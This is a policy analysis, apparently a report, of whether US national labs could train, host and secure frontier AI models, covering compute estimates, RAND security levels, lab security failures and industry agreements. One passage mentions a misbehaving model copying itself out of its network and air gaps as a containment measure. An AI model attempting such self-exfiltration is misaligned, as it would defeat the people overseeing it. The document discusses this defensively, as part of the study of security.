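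Gibbons begins her discussion of authority with the fact that a US president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of a frontier developer, by choosing to release a model, also makes decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But a warhead kills within an hour of one person's order, whereas a released model does its damage later, when some of its many users misuse it. Two experts she quotes have written that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful in one respect, as a warning against leaving so much to single individuals. She wants to give the government time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a wartime-style race would tend to use up that time.

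Her point about release is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lab to train frontier models. The weapons labs have one customer and make a product that nobody will sell. AI developers improve their models partly by selling them to millions of people and learning from what goes wrong. A lab that trained a frontier model would have to either restrict access to it and lose most of that feedback, or release it, which the weapons labs' past work has not prepared them to do.

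The best reply is that the labs can be useful even if the analogy between AI and the nuclear bomb is wrong. Guarding model weights is a practical skill whether or not the weights resemble a bomb, and the weapons labs' knowledge applies directly where the danger is itself nuclear.

Another reply comes from the history of who held nuclear weapons. For some years the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces, kept the bombs it made. The Energy Department still designs and maintains the warheads that the Pentagon deploys. That separation should have some appeal for anyone who shares Gibbons's worry about concentrated power, and neither a company nor the Pentagon alone would provide it.

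The reply works for holding and testing models, but even there it has a limit, because one president commands both the Energy and Defense departments. Eighty years of divided custody of nuclear weapons have left the launch decision with the president. Moving a model from a company to a lab would transfer the decision about its use from one person to another, unless Congress passed a law requiring more than one person to decide.

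### Where the views part

Much of the argument over hosts is about five questions of fact, and people who agreed on the answers would probably agree on most of the rest.

1. Computing power. The companies have the chips that train frontier models. Anyone who wants a lab, the NSA or a new body to do the training has to say where an equivalent supply would come from, and how quickly. The question hardly touches testing. The case for company sites would weaken if the government could buy or commandeer chips on a developer's scale, and it would be close to decisive if the government could not.

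2. Secrecy. The people most afraid of theft want the weights on classified networks. The Pentagon, the NSA and the weapons labs have such networks, and a Commerce Department body would have to build or borrow them. The accord's four layers are about what models do and leave the theft of weights aside. But a secret agency can leak as well. Edward Snowden took a huge store of NSA documents in 2013, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. So the useful comparison is between what a host has actually managed to protect and what a company could protect with government help.

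3. Working ties with companies. A developer will presumably show more to a host that it doesn't fear. That favors a neutral lab or CAISI over the Pentagon, which is a customer and an enforcer at once. Yet the Pentagon announced its eight agreements about two months after it blacklisted Anthropic, so fear had not kept the industry away. The better test is whether a developer will give any host more than access to a finished model, such as its weights or the details of its training.

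4. Law and money. The Pentagon can act now, through contracts and perhaps the Defense Production Act, and it has funds to spend. The labs have sites, staff and budgets, but their sponsors in the department set their missions. An enlarged CAISI would need new powers from Congress, and a wholly new agency would need a law to exist at all. One bill could reverse the order. The Hawley-Blumenthal proposal would give the Energy Department the right to demand models from every large developer, a power that no agency has used the Defense Production Act to claim.

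5. People. If frontier skill is mostly tacit, the host that matters is the one where the researchers will agree to work. Staying put asks nothing of them. A move to the Pentagon would ask some to accept uses of their work that Anthropic refused to allow. The labs' contractors could make better offers than an ordinary agency, but still not the offers of a company whose shares might make its staff rich. Many AI researchers are also foreign citizens, who cannot normally get a clearance, and every host with classified networks would have to do without them or keep them on the unclassified side.

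## Whether the labs have the computing power

The national laboratories could train a model as large as most of those Anthropic released in 2026, but the training would occupy their best machine for two or three months. A frontier developer uses many times that much computing power all year round. Argonne's planned machine, Solstice, would shorten a single training run to about two weeks, but the labs would still have far less computing power than the companies.

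### What is running and what is on order

The labs' largest computers get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Five of the machines running in December 2026 matter for AI.

| Machine and lab | Chips | Owner | Main purpose | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,500 AMD MI300A | Government | Secret nuclear weapons simulations for all three weapons labs | 2024 |
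| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 37,900 AMD MI250X | Government | Unclassified science | 2022 |
| Aurora, Argonne | 63,700 Intel GPU Max | Government | Unclassified science | 2025 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Government | Weapons science and AI, including OpenAI's models | 2024 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, probably under 10,000 | Shared with AMD | AI for science | 2026 |

The figure for Lux is an estimate based on its speed. Lux ranked 14th on the November list of the world's fastest supercomputers (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), and a machine with 10,000 of those chips would probably have ranked higher.

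Five more machines are on order.

| Machine and lab | Chips | Partners | Main purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | AI for science | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | Training large AI models for science | None announced with the plan |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | HPE, Nvidia | Classified weapons work | 2027 to 2028 |
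| Vision, Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | HPE, Nvidia | Unclassified science and AI | 2027 to 2028 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | HPE, AMD | Successor to Frontier | Delivery in 2028 |

Equinox may be late. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux on November 20 as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running. The department announced the chip types for Discovery, Mission and Vision but not the chip counts, so outsiders can't calculate how fast they will train a model. Solstice is the one that would change the labs' position, since it would have more than five times El Capitan's training speed.

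### Why the supercomputer ranking is a poor guide

The labs look stronger on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place from El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all Department of Energy machines, ranked second through fourth, and the order at the top was the same in November.

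A machine earns its score by solving an enormous set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of every number. Physicists need that precision because a simulated warhead explosion takes very many steps, and small rounding errors at each one can add up to a wrong answer. Training an AI model needs much less precision. Each step changes billions of model weights by small, rather noisy amounts, so 16-bit numbers, with about three digits, are usually good enough. Chips also process shorter numbers much faster. AMD rates the MI300A at about 61 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 980 trillion 16-bit ones.

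LineShine, which has no GPUs, ranks first in 64-bit speed, a title that *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James 2026) calls "Not an AI crown." On a separate test that allows lower precision for most of the work, it came fourth, with 7.92 exaflops (an exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) against 16.7 for El Capitan.

AI companies also have little reason to submit their machines to the list. Microsoft submitted Eagle, which ranked seventh in June, but the biggest AI clusters are absent. Shilov (2026) reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, while AI data centers were buying up new hardware. A lab can therefore rank near the top of the list and still have far less computing power than companies that never submitted a score.

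Vendors' figures can overstate computing power. Nvidia and Oracle advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops of AI performance for Solstice and Equinox, but that figure assumes favorable conditions and 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one. The two machines would reach about 275 exaflops in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

### One training run, worked through

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure covers both pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and developers reward good results. Sam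 McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, confirmed this on Twitter, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

The same number is the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so on Kaplan's account most of the year's Claude models would escape its tests.

The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the machine does each second:

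time = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (chips × 16-bit operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use)

One third of theoretical speed is a reasonable estimate, because chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory and from other chips. Nvidia rates a Blackwell chip at 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 would perform 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> in theory and about 8.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> in practice. At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 1.2 million seconds, or about two weeks. El Capitan, which has fewer and slower chips, would need about 80 days.

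The TOP500's lower-precision test is a rough check because it measures performance on an actual machine. The last column of the table divides 10<sup>26</sup> by each machine's score on that test.

| Machine | 16-bit speed per chip (operations per second) | Time at one third of rated speed | Time at measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice (planned) | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 14 days | Not yet built |
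| Aurora | 0.84 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 65 days | 100 days |
| El Capitan | 0.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 80 days | 69 days |
| Equinox (planned) | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 139 days | No score |
| Frontier | 0.38 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 months | 101 days |
| Venado | 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Nearly 4 years | No score |

The two methods agree well for El Capitan but disagree for Aurora, which reached only about a fifth of its rated speed in the test, and for Frontier, which reached nearly four fifths. Training a model is less regular work than solving equations, so Frontier would probably do worse in training than in the test. But these differences amount to a few months, and no reasonable choice of inputs makes the run impossible on El Capitan or trivial on Venado. Developers who train partly in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the times further, perhaps by half.

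### What a developer does with the rest of its chips

The final training run uses a small part of a developer's computing power. Researchers first test data, designs and training methods in many smaller experiments, then do trial runs of increasing size to find problems. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Epoch has also estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on experiments.

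Anthropic can train a strong model with Kaplan's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations because it has spent years learning how to get more from each one. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab that used El Capitan for 80 days without Anthropic's knowledge would end up with a weaker model. It could try to get that knowledge by hiring the companies' researchers or by repeating their experiments, but it has no machines to spare for the experiments.

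Developers also need chips to run their models for customers. A lab would need fewer chips for this, since it would serve thousands of government users instead of hundreds of millions of people. It would still need some, because reinforcement learning also involves running the model constantly.

The labs already use their machines for other work. The weapons labs use El Capitan to check, without test explosions, that nuclear weapons still work. The last US test explosion was in 1992. An 80-day run would take more than a fifth of the machine's year. It would also have to be done on a classified network, cut off from the internet, where many AI researchers could not work. On Frontier and Aurora, the department awards up to 60 percent of the time through a yearly competition among scientists. The government could displace all of these users in an emergency, but not every few months, which is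 how often the leading companies release models.

The largest company sites have much more computing power than anything at the labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. That site began with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. Four doublings would bring the record to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000, and El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together to about 110,000 at their rated speeds. One company site would then have about 14 times the computing power of the three largest lab machines combined, and the leading developers use several sites. Solstice would add another 250,000 to the labs' total, about a sixth of the record.

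Those figures are based on a trend rather than a count of any one developer's chips, but they are consistent with estimates of who owns AI computing. Epoch estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, as reported in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026), a Russian article on the November ranking.

### How large a national project could get

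Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the companies' chips and spent as freely as it did on the Apollo program. Their figure was 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which is 2,000 times the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models and about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote in July 2025. El Capitan would need roughly 380 years to complete a run of that size.

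Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first assumes three years of spending at Apollo's peak share of US economic output, about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year today. Four fifths of the money goes to hardware, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year. A 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the chips' top speed would then reach 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives about 27 million H100 equivalents and a run of roughly 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

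Electricity seemed to be an obstacle the government could overcome. Such a cluster would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own equipment orders first.

The paper acknowledges that it assumes ample money and political support. It also notes that a war over Taiwan, a likely reason for starting such a project, could cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. A buyer on this scale would push up prices, and extra money can't fully make up for the time that trial runs take.

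No project has begun, so a run of that size by the end of 2027 now looks out of reach. But the spending behind the estimate looks more plausible than it did. Epoch found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, well above the Apollo share, and companies paid for most of it. A government project would therefore contribute more by pooling the computing power companies already own than by spending more. Berg and Ho thought pooling alone would make four to five times as much computing power available to the largest project and bring progress forward by about a year.

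The government could pool chips without moving them to a lab. The two places Berg and Ho discuss for a giant cluster are Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania, both sites of large private developments. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, and the cluster they imagined would need around 250 times as much. If the government wanted the biggest possible training run soon, it would have a strong reason to leave the chips where they already have power.

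### Buying machines fast enough

The labs have traditionally bought each supercomputer as a large custom project. The department announced El Capitan's contract in 2019, and the machine reached the top of the TOP500 in November 2024. Aurora took longer. Intel won the contract in 2015 for delivery in 2018, then dropped the chip at the center of the design, and scientists did not get full access to the rebuilt machine until January 2025. Poneman noticed that this schedule doesn't match the yearly release of new chips.

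The next machines at Los Alamos will have the same difficulty. Mission and Vision will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform for 2026. The NNSA expects to finish installing the two machines in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), and Nvidia's published plans include a newer design for each of those years. This matters less to the weapons labs than to an AI developer, because scientists can use a stable machine for five years or more. According to the department's release, Los Alamos also helped to shape the chips for its own kinds of work, such as programs that move a lot of data in and out of memory.

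Oak Ridge got Lux much more quickly. AMD and the department announced it in October 2025, and it was on the TOP500 list 13 months later. They saved time by sharing the cost and the machine. Lux and Discovery are part of a $1 billion deal in which the companies supply equipment and capital, the lab provides the site, and both sides use the computers. Argonne's arrangement with Nvidia and Oracle is also a partnership.

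The drawback is that the lab no longer decides alone who uses the machine. Arena Physica plans to train its next model, which predicts electromagnetic fields, on Lux with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). It has not disclosed how much of the machine it will get. A small specialized model would take little research time from others. But if the government wanted all of Solstice for a secret training run, it would first have to settle what it owed its partners, and its planners would be wise to write those terms into the contract now.

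Not every lab has reached even that stage. FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission* reported that Pacific Northwest was still asking companies in early 2026 how to design, build and run an AI data center. A lab normally asks such questions before it writes purchase requirements.

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who left the Berkeley lab's supercomputing center for Microsoft, thinks the government has missed its chance to play a leading part in AI. He argues that a lab can tolerate a supercomputer arriving six months late because the delay only holds up some research. AI companies can gain or lose fortunes over the same delay, so they will always push harder. He adds that politics limits where the government can build, and that a data center considered large in Washington, at 50 megawatts, is not large by industry standards. Lockwood also worries about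 budgets that rise and fall from year to year, which drive away staff and make companies wary of long partnerships.

Microsoft sells AI computing, so Lockwood was not neutral, but the chip figures support his argument about training. Lux partly addresses his point about speed, though it is small by company standards. Lockwood does see a role for the government in scientific computing that needs 64-bit precision, in applying AI to science, and in making AI trustworthy and secure. The labs' existing machines are well suited to that work. Even Venado's 2,560 chips are plenty for testing several models at once.

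### Private data centers on department land

The department is better supplied with land than with chips. In July 2025 it chose four sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four have room to build, and their staff or neighbors are used to nuclear facilities, which could help a company that wants its own reactor. The department then invited developers to submit proposals.

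The Department of Energy had set a target of having data centers running by the end of 2027. According to Epoch, the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer that started building in early 2026 at that pace would only just meet the target. New reactors would take longer, so the first buildings would have to run on gas or grid electricity.

These projects could eventually hold more AI chips than all 17 labs own. The companies would own those chips, but the department could bargain for a share of the computing in return for the land, much as Oak Ridge gets time on Lux for housing it. Without such a term in the lease, a neighboring lab would have no more claim to the chips than any other customer.

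## Whether the labs can keep frontier models secret

A frontier model would probably be harder to steal from a weapons lab's classified network than from the company that trained it. Argonne and the other science labs lack this advantage because thousands of outside researchers log in to their computers over the internet. Either kind of lab could protect only its own copies, so the model could still be stolen from the developer.

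### How a weapons lab protects its secrets

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia protect nuclear secrets in layers, so someone who gets past one still faces the others. Armed guards patrol the sites and check badges, and staff do classified work in locked, alarmed areas where they may not bring a phone.

Staff need a clearance to enter those areas without an escort. They need a Q clearance, the department's rough equivalent of Top Secret, for the most sensitive weapons information. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and interview people who know the applicant. The investigation usually takes months. Applicants normally have to be US citizens, although the department can authorize a foreign scientist to see a limited amount of classified material.

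Staff with a Q clearance may read classified information only if their own work requires it, a rule known as "need to know." The department sorts its most sensitive weapons data into categories called sigmas, and access to one does not give a scientist access to another.

Nuclear secrecy also has an unusual legal basis. Information ordinarily becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have hardly tested this rule. In 1979 the government got a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

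The labs' classified computers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, which makes theft much harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into an offline plant, probably on a USB drive. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a similar warning about the labs in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* and adds that much AI work happens in less restricted systems around the classified ones.

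### Which layers would cover an AI model

The labs could protect model weights with guards, locked rooms and air gaps without any change in the law. The Atomic Energy Act automatically makes nuclear information secret, but extending that rule to general-purpose AI models would require a change in the law. If a lab trained a model on warhead data, it would have to treat the weights as secret too, but that would be a specialized model for weapons scientists.

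For other subjects, officials classify information under an executive order, which covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The order therefore doesn't cover weights that OpenAI trained and keeps on its own servers. It might cover a copy in a lab's custody, and it would more easily cover a model that the government paid for.

Whether the weights are classified affects the other layers because the government gives clearances to people who need classified information. It could not simply clear everyone at a company who works on unclassified weights. The penalties also differ. Passing Restricted Data to a foreign power to harm the United States can bring life in prison, while economic espionage carries at most 15 years.

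The AI law Poneman wants, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, could close these gaps. But a rule making AI research secret from the moment it is created would be hard to enforce, because much of the field's basic knowledge is already public.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies.

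| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Very limited access to weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
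| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Limiting outgoing data is meant to slow theft by exploiting the large size of frontier models. If hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the building, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

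The experts agreed much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The ratings below are estimates based on how the labs operate. RAND did not rate the labs, and accurate ratings would depend on details that the weapons labs keep secret.

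| Layer | Weapons lab, classified side | Science lab, open supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Site and guards | SL4 to SL5 | SL2 to SL3 |
| Vetting of people | SL4 to SL5 | SL2 |
| Limits on who sees what | SL3 to SL4 | SL2 |
| Network | SL5, if the air gap holds | SL2 |
| Chips and other hardware | SL3 | SL2 to SL3 |

RAND's levels are cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A weapons lab would therefore rate about SL3 overall because of its hardware. SL4 requires an audit of the source code of all hardware, and SL5 requires the organization to build its own equipment or buy from an extremely reliable source. The weapons labs buy commercial chips from AMD and Nvidia. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in current commercial AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep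 their memory private, and chipmakers' security plans generally leave out physical attacks.

A science lab's open supercomputer does badly because its purpose is to let outsiders log in from their own universities and run their own code, but SL3 requires anyone using the weights to go through a narrow, closely watched interface. Argonne or Oak Ridge could isolate part of a machine and approach SL3 there, but other users would lose that part.

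Solstice, the planned machine best suited to training a large model, will be at Argonne, so the labs' best AI computing and best security will be in different places. Moving either would take years.

### The case that the companies are too exposed

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that AI companies cannot keep their models from foreign spies. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security risks of AI. They concluded that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer.

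Their evidence comes from what they saw and what people told them. They toured a large AI data center with former special forces soldiers, who worked out how to disable the $2 billion site with an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two security flaws, left unfixed for months, would together have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. A researcher at an unnamed developer described a running joke there that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

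Some of the claims have public support. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers stole a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' cloud data. But most of the 100-plus people Harris and Harris interviewed are anonymous, and long passages of their report are blacked out. They also heard about a theft of intellectual property from a big technology company's AI data center, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, but the company is unnamed. The claim that all the companies are penetrated rests largely on the judgment of former officials. It may be right, but outsiders can't check it, and the Harrises' firm, which advises governments on AI security, has some interest in governments taking the danger seriously.

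Better evidence that the companies fall short comes from their own staff. Thiergart and her colleagues drafted their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so developers evidently haven't reached it yet. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would put a company below SL2. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts every company below SL3 as of mid-2025.

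The draft standard copies much of its protection from the government: an air-gapped network, rooms built like those for secret intelligence, and two authorized people present at all times. But a company cannot give its staff government clearances. The drafters call their five-step vetting system the strongest practical private substitute, but they don't know whether it would be enough against an enemy with 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

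That is an argument for involving the government, and Harris and Harris thought that if a single department owned a national project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. But they recommended building a new data center far from any city rather than moving into the existing labs, because several teams had tentatively concluded that nobody could upgrade an existing data center enough. Most of the specialists they consulted also doubted the government could run the work well day to day.

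Moving weights to Los Alamos would protect a frontier model only if the developer's own copies were equally secure or no longer existed. RAND lists less secure duplicates among the ways that models get stolen, and a sensible thief would go after the copy that is easiest to steal.

Secure storage also does little about two other kinds of theft. Mahmood told the House committee on China in written testimony that Chinese companies use fraudulent accounts to question American models on a huge scale, then train their own models on the answers. A lab that kept a model to itself would prevent this, but a company with millions of customers can only make it harder. The second kind is theft of the methods for building models, which are easy to pass on. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a ten-minute conversation could convey an idea that makes training ten times cheaper. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic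 Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways that such know-how can escape. An air gap does not stop researchers from talking, though clearances and need-to-know rules help.

### The labs' own record

In the labs' worst security scandal, a House committee reported in May 1999 that China had stolen secret information on seven American warheads, including the W88 used on submarine-launched Trident missiles. The following month the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy," according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. It also found the weapons labs' computer networks "riddled with vulnerabilities," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999).

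Congress responded by creating the NNSA, which opened on March 1, 2000. The FBI's search for the suspected spy focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos who had copied secret weapons programs onto an unclassified network and portable tapes. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with spying for China. He pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized for his treatment.

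On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, which makes uranium parts for warheads. The NNSA owns the plant and a contractor runs it, though it isn't a national lab. The activists reached the building that holds much of the country's bomb-grade uranium, painted slogans on it and hammered at the wall. Cameras were broken, and guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. The plant suspended nuclear operations, and the company that supplied the guards lost its contract.

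In July 2025 hackers got into the NNSA, one of hundreds of victims, through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups that had been using the flaw since at least July 7 (Salem 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The Energy Department told ProPublica that it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no sensitive or classified information being compromised. In 2020 Russian hackers got into the department's business networks through software from the company SolarWinds, and the department reported no effect on its national security work.

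Spy agencies also have trouble keeping hackers out. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* that hackers breached an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026. One of his sources said the classified systems were unaffected.

The hackers who breached lab networks in 2020 and 2025 reached unclassified systems, not the ones that would hold a frontier model at a weapons lab. Defenders of the labs can also argue that the gravest failures led to reform. But the 1999 scandal concerned some of the most secret information the labs had, and it took years to surface. US intelligence learned of the suspected W88 theft in 1995, from a Chinese document dated 1988, so officials who sincerely say they know of no stolen secrets can be wrong.

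The breaches of unclassified systems also matter more for AI than they did for warheads, because Frontier, Aurora and the planned Solstice are all unclassified machines. A model on one of them would be exposed to the kind of attack that succeeded in 2025.

The reforms have a mixed record. Within months of the NNSA's opening, two hard drives with nuclear weapons data disappeared from a Los Alamos vault and turned up behind a copying machine. In 2006 police found classified Los Alamos documents in the home of a former contract worker during a drug investigation. The Y-12 break-in came 12 years after the NNSA took charge, and in 2014 a panel set up by Congress judged that the reform had failed. Still, no foreign government is publicly known to have taken secrets directly off a lab's classified network since 1999. The NSA has a worse record, having lost secrets to Edward Snowden and the Shadow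 Brokers, though it may be a more tempting target.

### What isolation costs

A model on an isolated network goes out of date. The OpenAI models on Los Alamos's classified network cannot be updated over the internet, so someone has to bring in each new version and get it approved. New models come out so often that a slow approval process would leave weapons scientists a generation behind.

Training on an isolated network would be harder still. Under the standard that Thiergart and her colleagues drafted, researchers would have to write and test all code elsewhere and have it approved before running it on the computers that hold the weights. Staff would also screen all outside training data for hidden attacks, although nobody yet has a reliable way to detect them. Each store of weights would have to stay in one building, and large transfers would go on encrypted disks. The drafters acknowledge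 that this might make it impossible to spread a training run across several sites. Experiments that didn't use the weights could go faster on a separate part of the network.

The clearance rules would shrink the staff. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights. A senior researcher at one frontier developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born. Many may now be citizens, but others could not get a Q clearance. Harris and Harris consider the government's process too slow for an AI project and want private firms to do faster checks, along with more use of the limited authorizations for foreign scientists. They also claim that Chinese intelligence targets people by ethnicity, but Wen Ho Lee's case is a reason for caution about that claim. A project that acted on it by treating Chinese-American researchers as suspects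 could lose good people without catching a spy.

Wentz of CSIS notes that hackers trying to steal a company's AI model from a lab that also does nuclear weapons work could appear to be probing nuclear systems. The United States might then retaliate much more strongly than it would over ordinary commercial spying. Fear of retaliation could deter some thieves, but the retaliation could also turn a theft into an international crisis.

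An air gap that keeps thieves out also makes it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to the outside world, and Thiergart and her colleagues note that defenses against spies and against such models largely overlap. But the air gap also makes the model harder for outsiders to check. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, needs direct access to the weights, and under the draft standard an outside researcher without the highest clearance would need an escort at all times.

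The weapons labs already have a partial solution to the problem of checking secret work. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warheads, and JASON, a group of independent scientists with clearances, has advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades. Two labs could check each other's AI models in the same way. The reviewers would still need the government's permission, and the public would usually have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

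## What the agreements with AI companies actually gave the labs

Since January 2025, agreements with AI companies have given the labs plenty of access to finished models but very little knowledge of how to build them. Only OpenAI's deal with Los Alamos put a frontier developer's model weights on a lab's own computer. Under the other agreements, lab staff use models that stay on company machines, or the lab and the company have agreed to discuss projects later.

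### Three legal forms

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two organizations hope to do together, and it usually commits neither of them to spend money or deliver anything. A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract for joint research. The lab can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the company, and the two sides agree in advance who owns the results. In an ordinary purchase, the lab's operating contractor buys a product or subscription, and both sides must keep to the terms.

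Companies and officials tend to call all of these "partnerships." A cooperative research agreement would be the most useful kind for a lab that wanted to learn how frontier developers work, because staff from both sides do the research together. None of the announcements used to compile the table mentions such an agreement.

The last row covers the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body that connects companies with the labs.

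| Agreement | Who holds the weights | Whose computers run the model | Data it may see | Who pays | Does it bind? | Degree of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Venado, January 2025 | Los Alamos has a copy | The government's | Classified data from the three weapons labs | Not disclosed | Probably, but the terms are not public | Holding weights |
| AI Jam, February 2025 | The companies | Probably the companies' | Scientists' test problems, presumably unclassified | Not disclosed | No lasting commitment | Using models |
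| Claude at Livermore, July 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic's or its cloud suppliers' | Unclassified data, with limits | Presumably the lab | Yes, if it is an ordinary purchase | Using models |
| Memoranda with 24 organizations, December 2025 | No change | None | None until a later agreement | Nobody yet | Generally not | None |
| Genesis Mission Consortium, February 2026 | Presumably the companies | Partly the companies' | Not disclosed | Members have pledged over $800 million | Not disclosed | Using models, perhaps training specialized ones |

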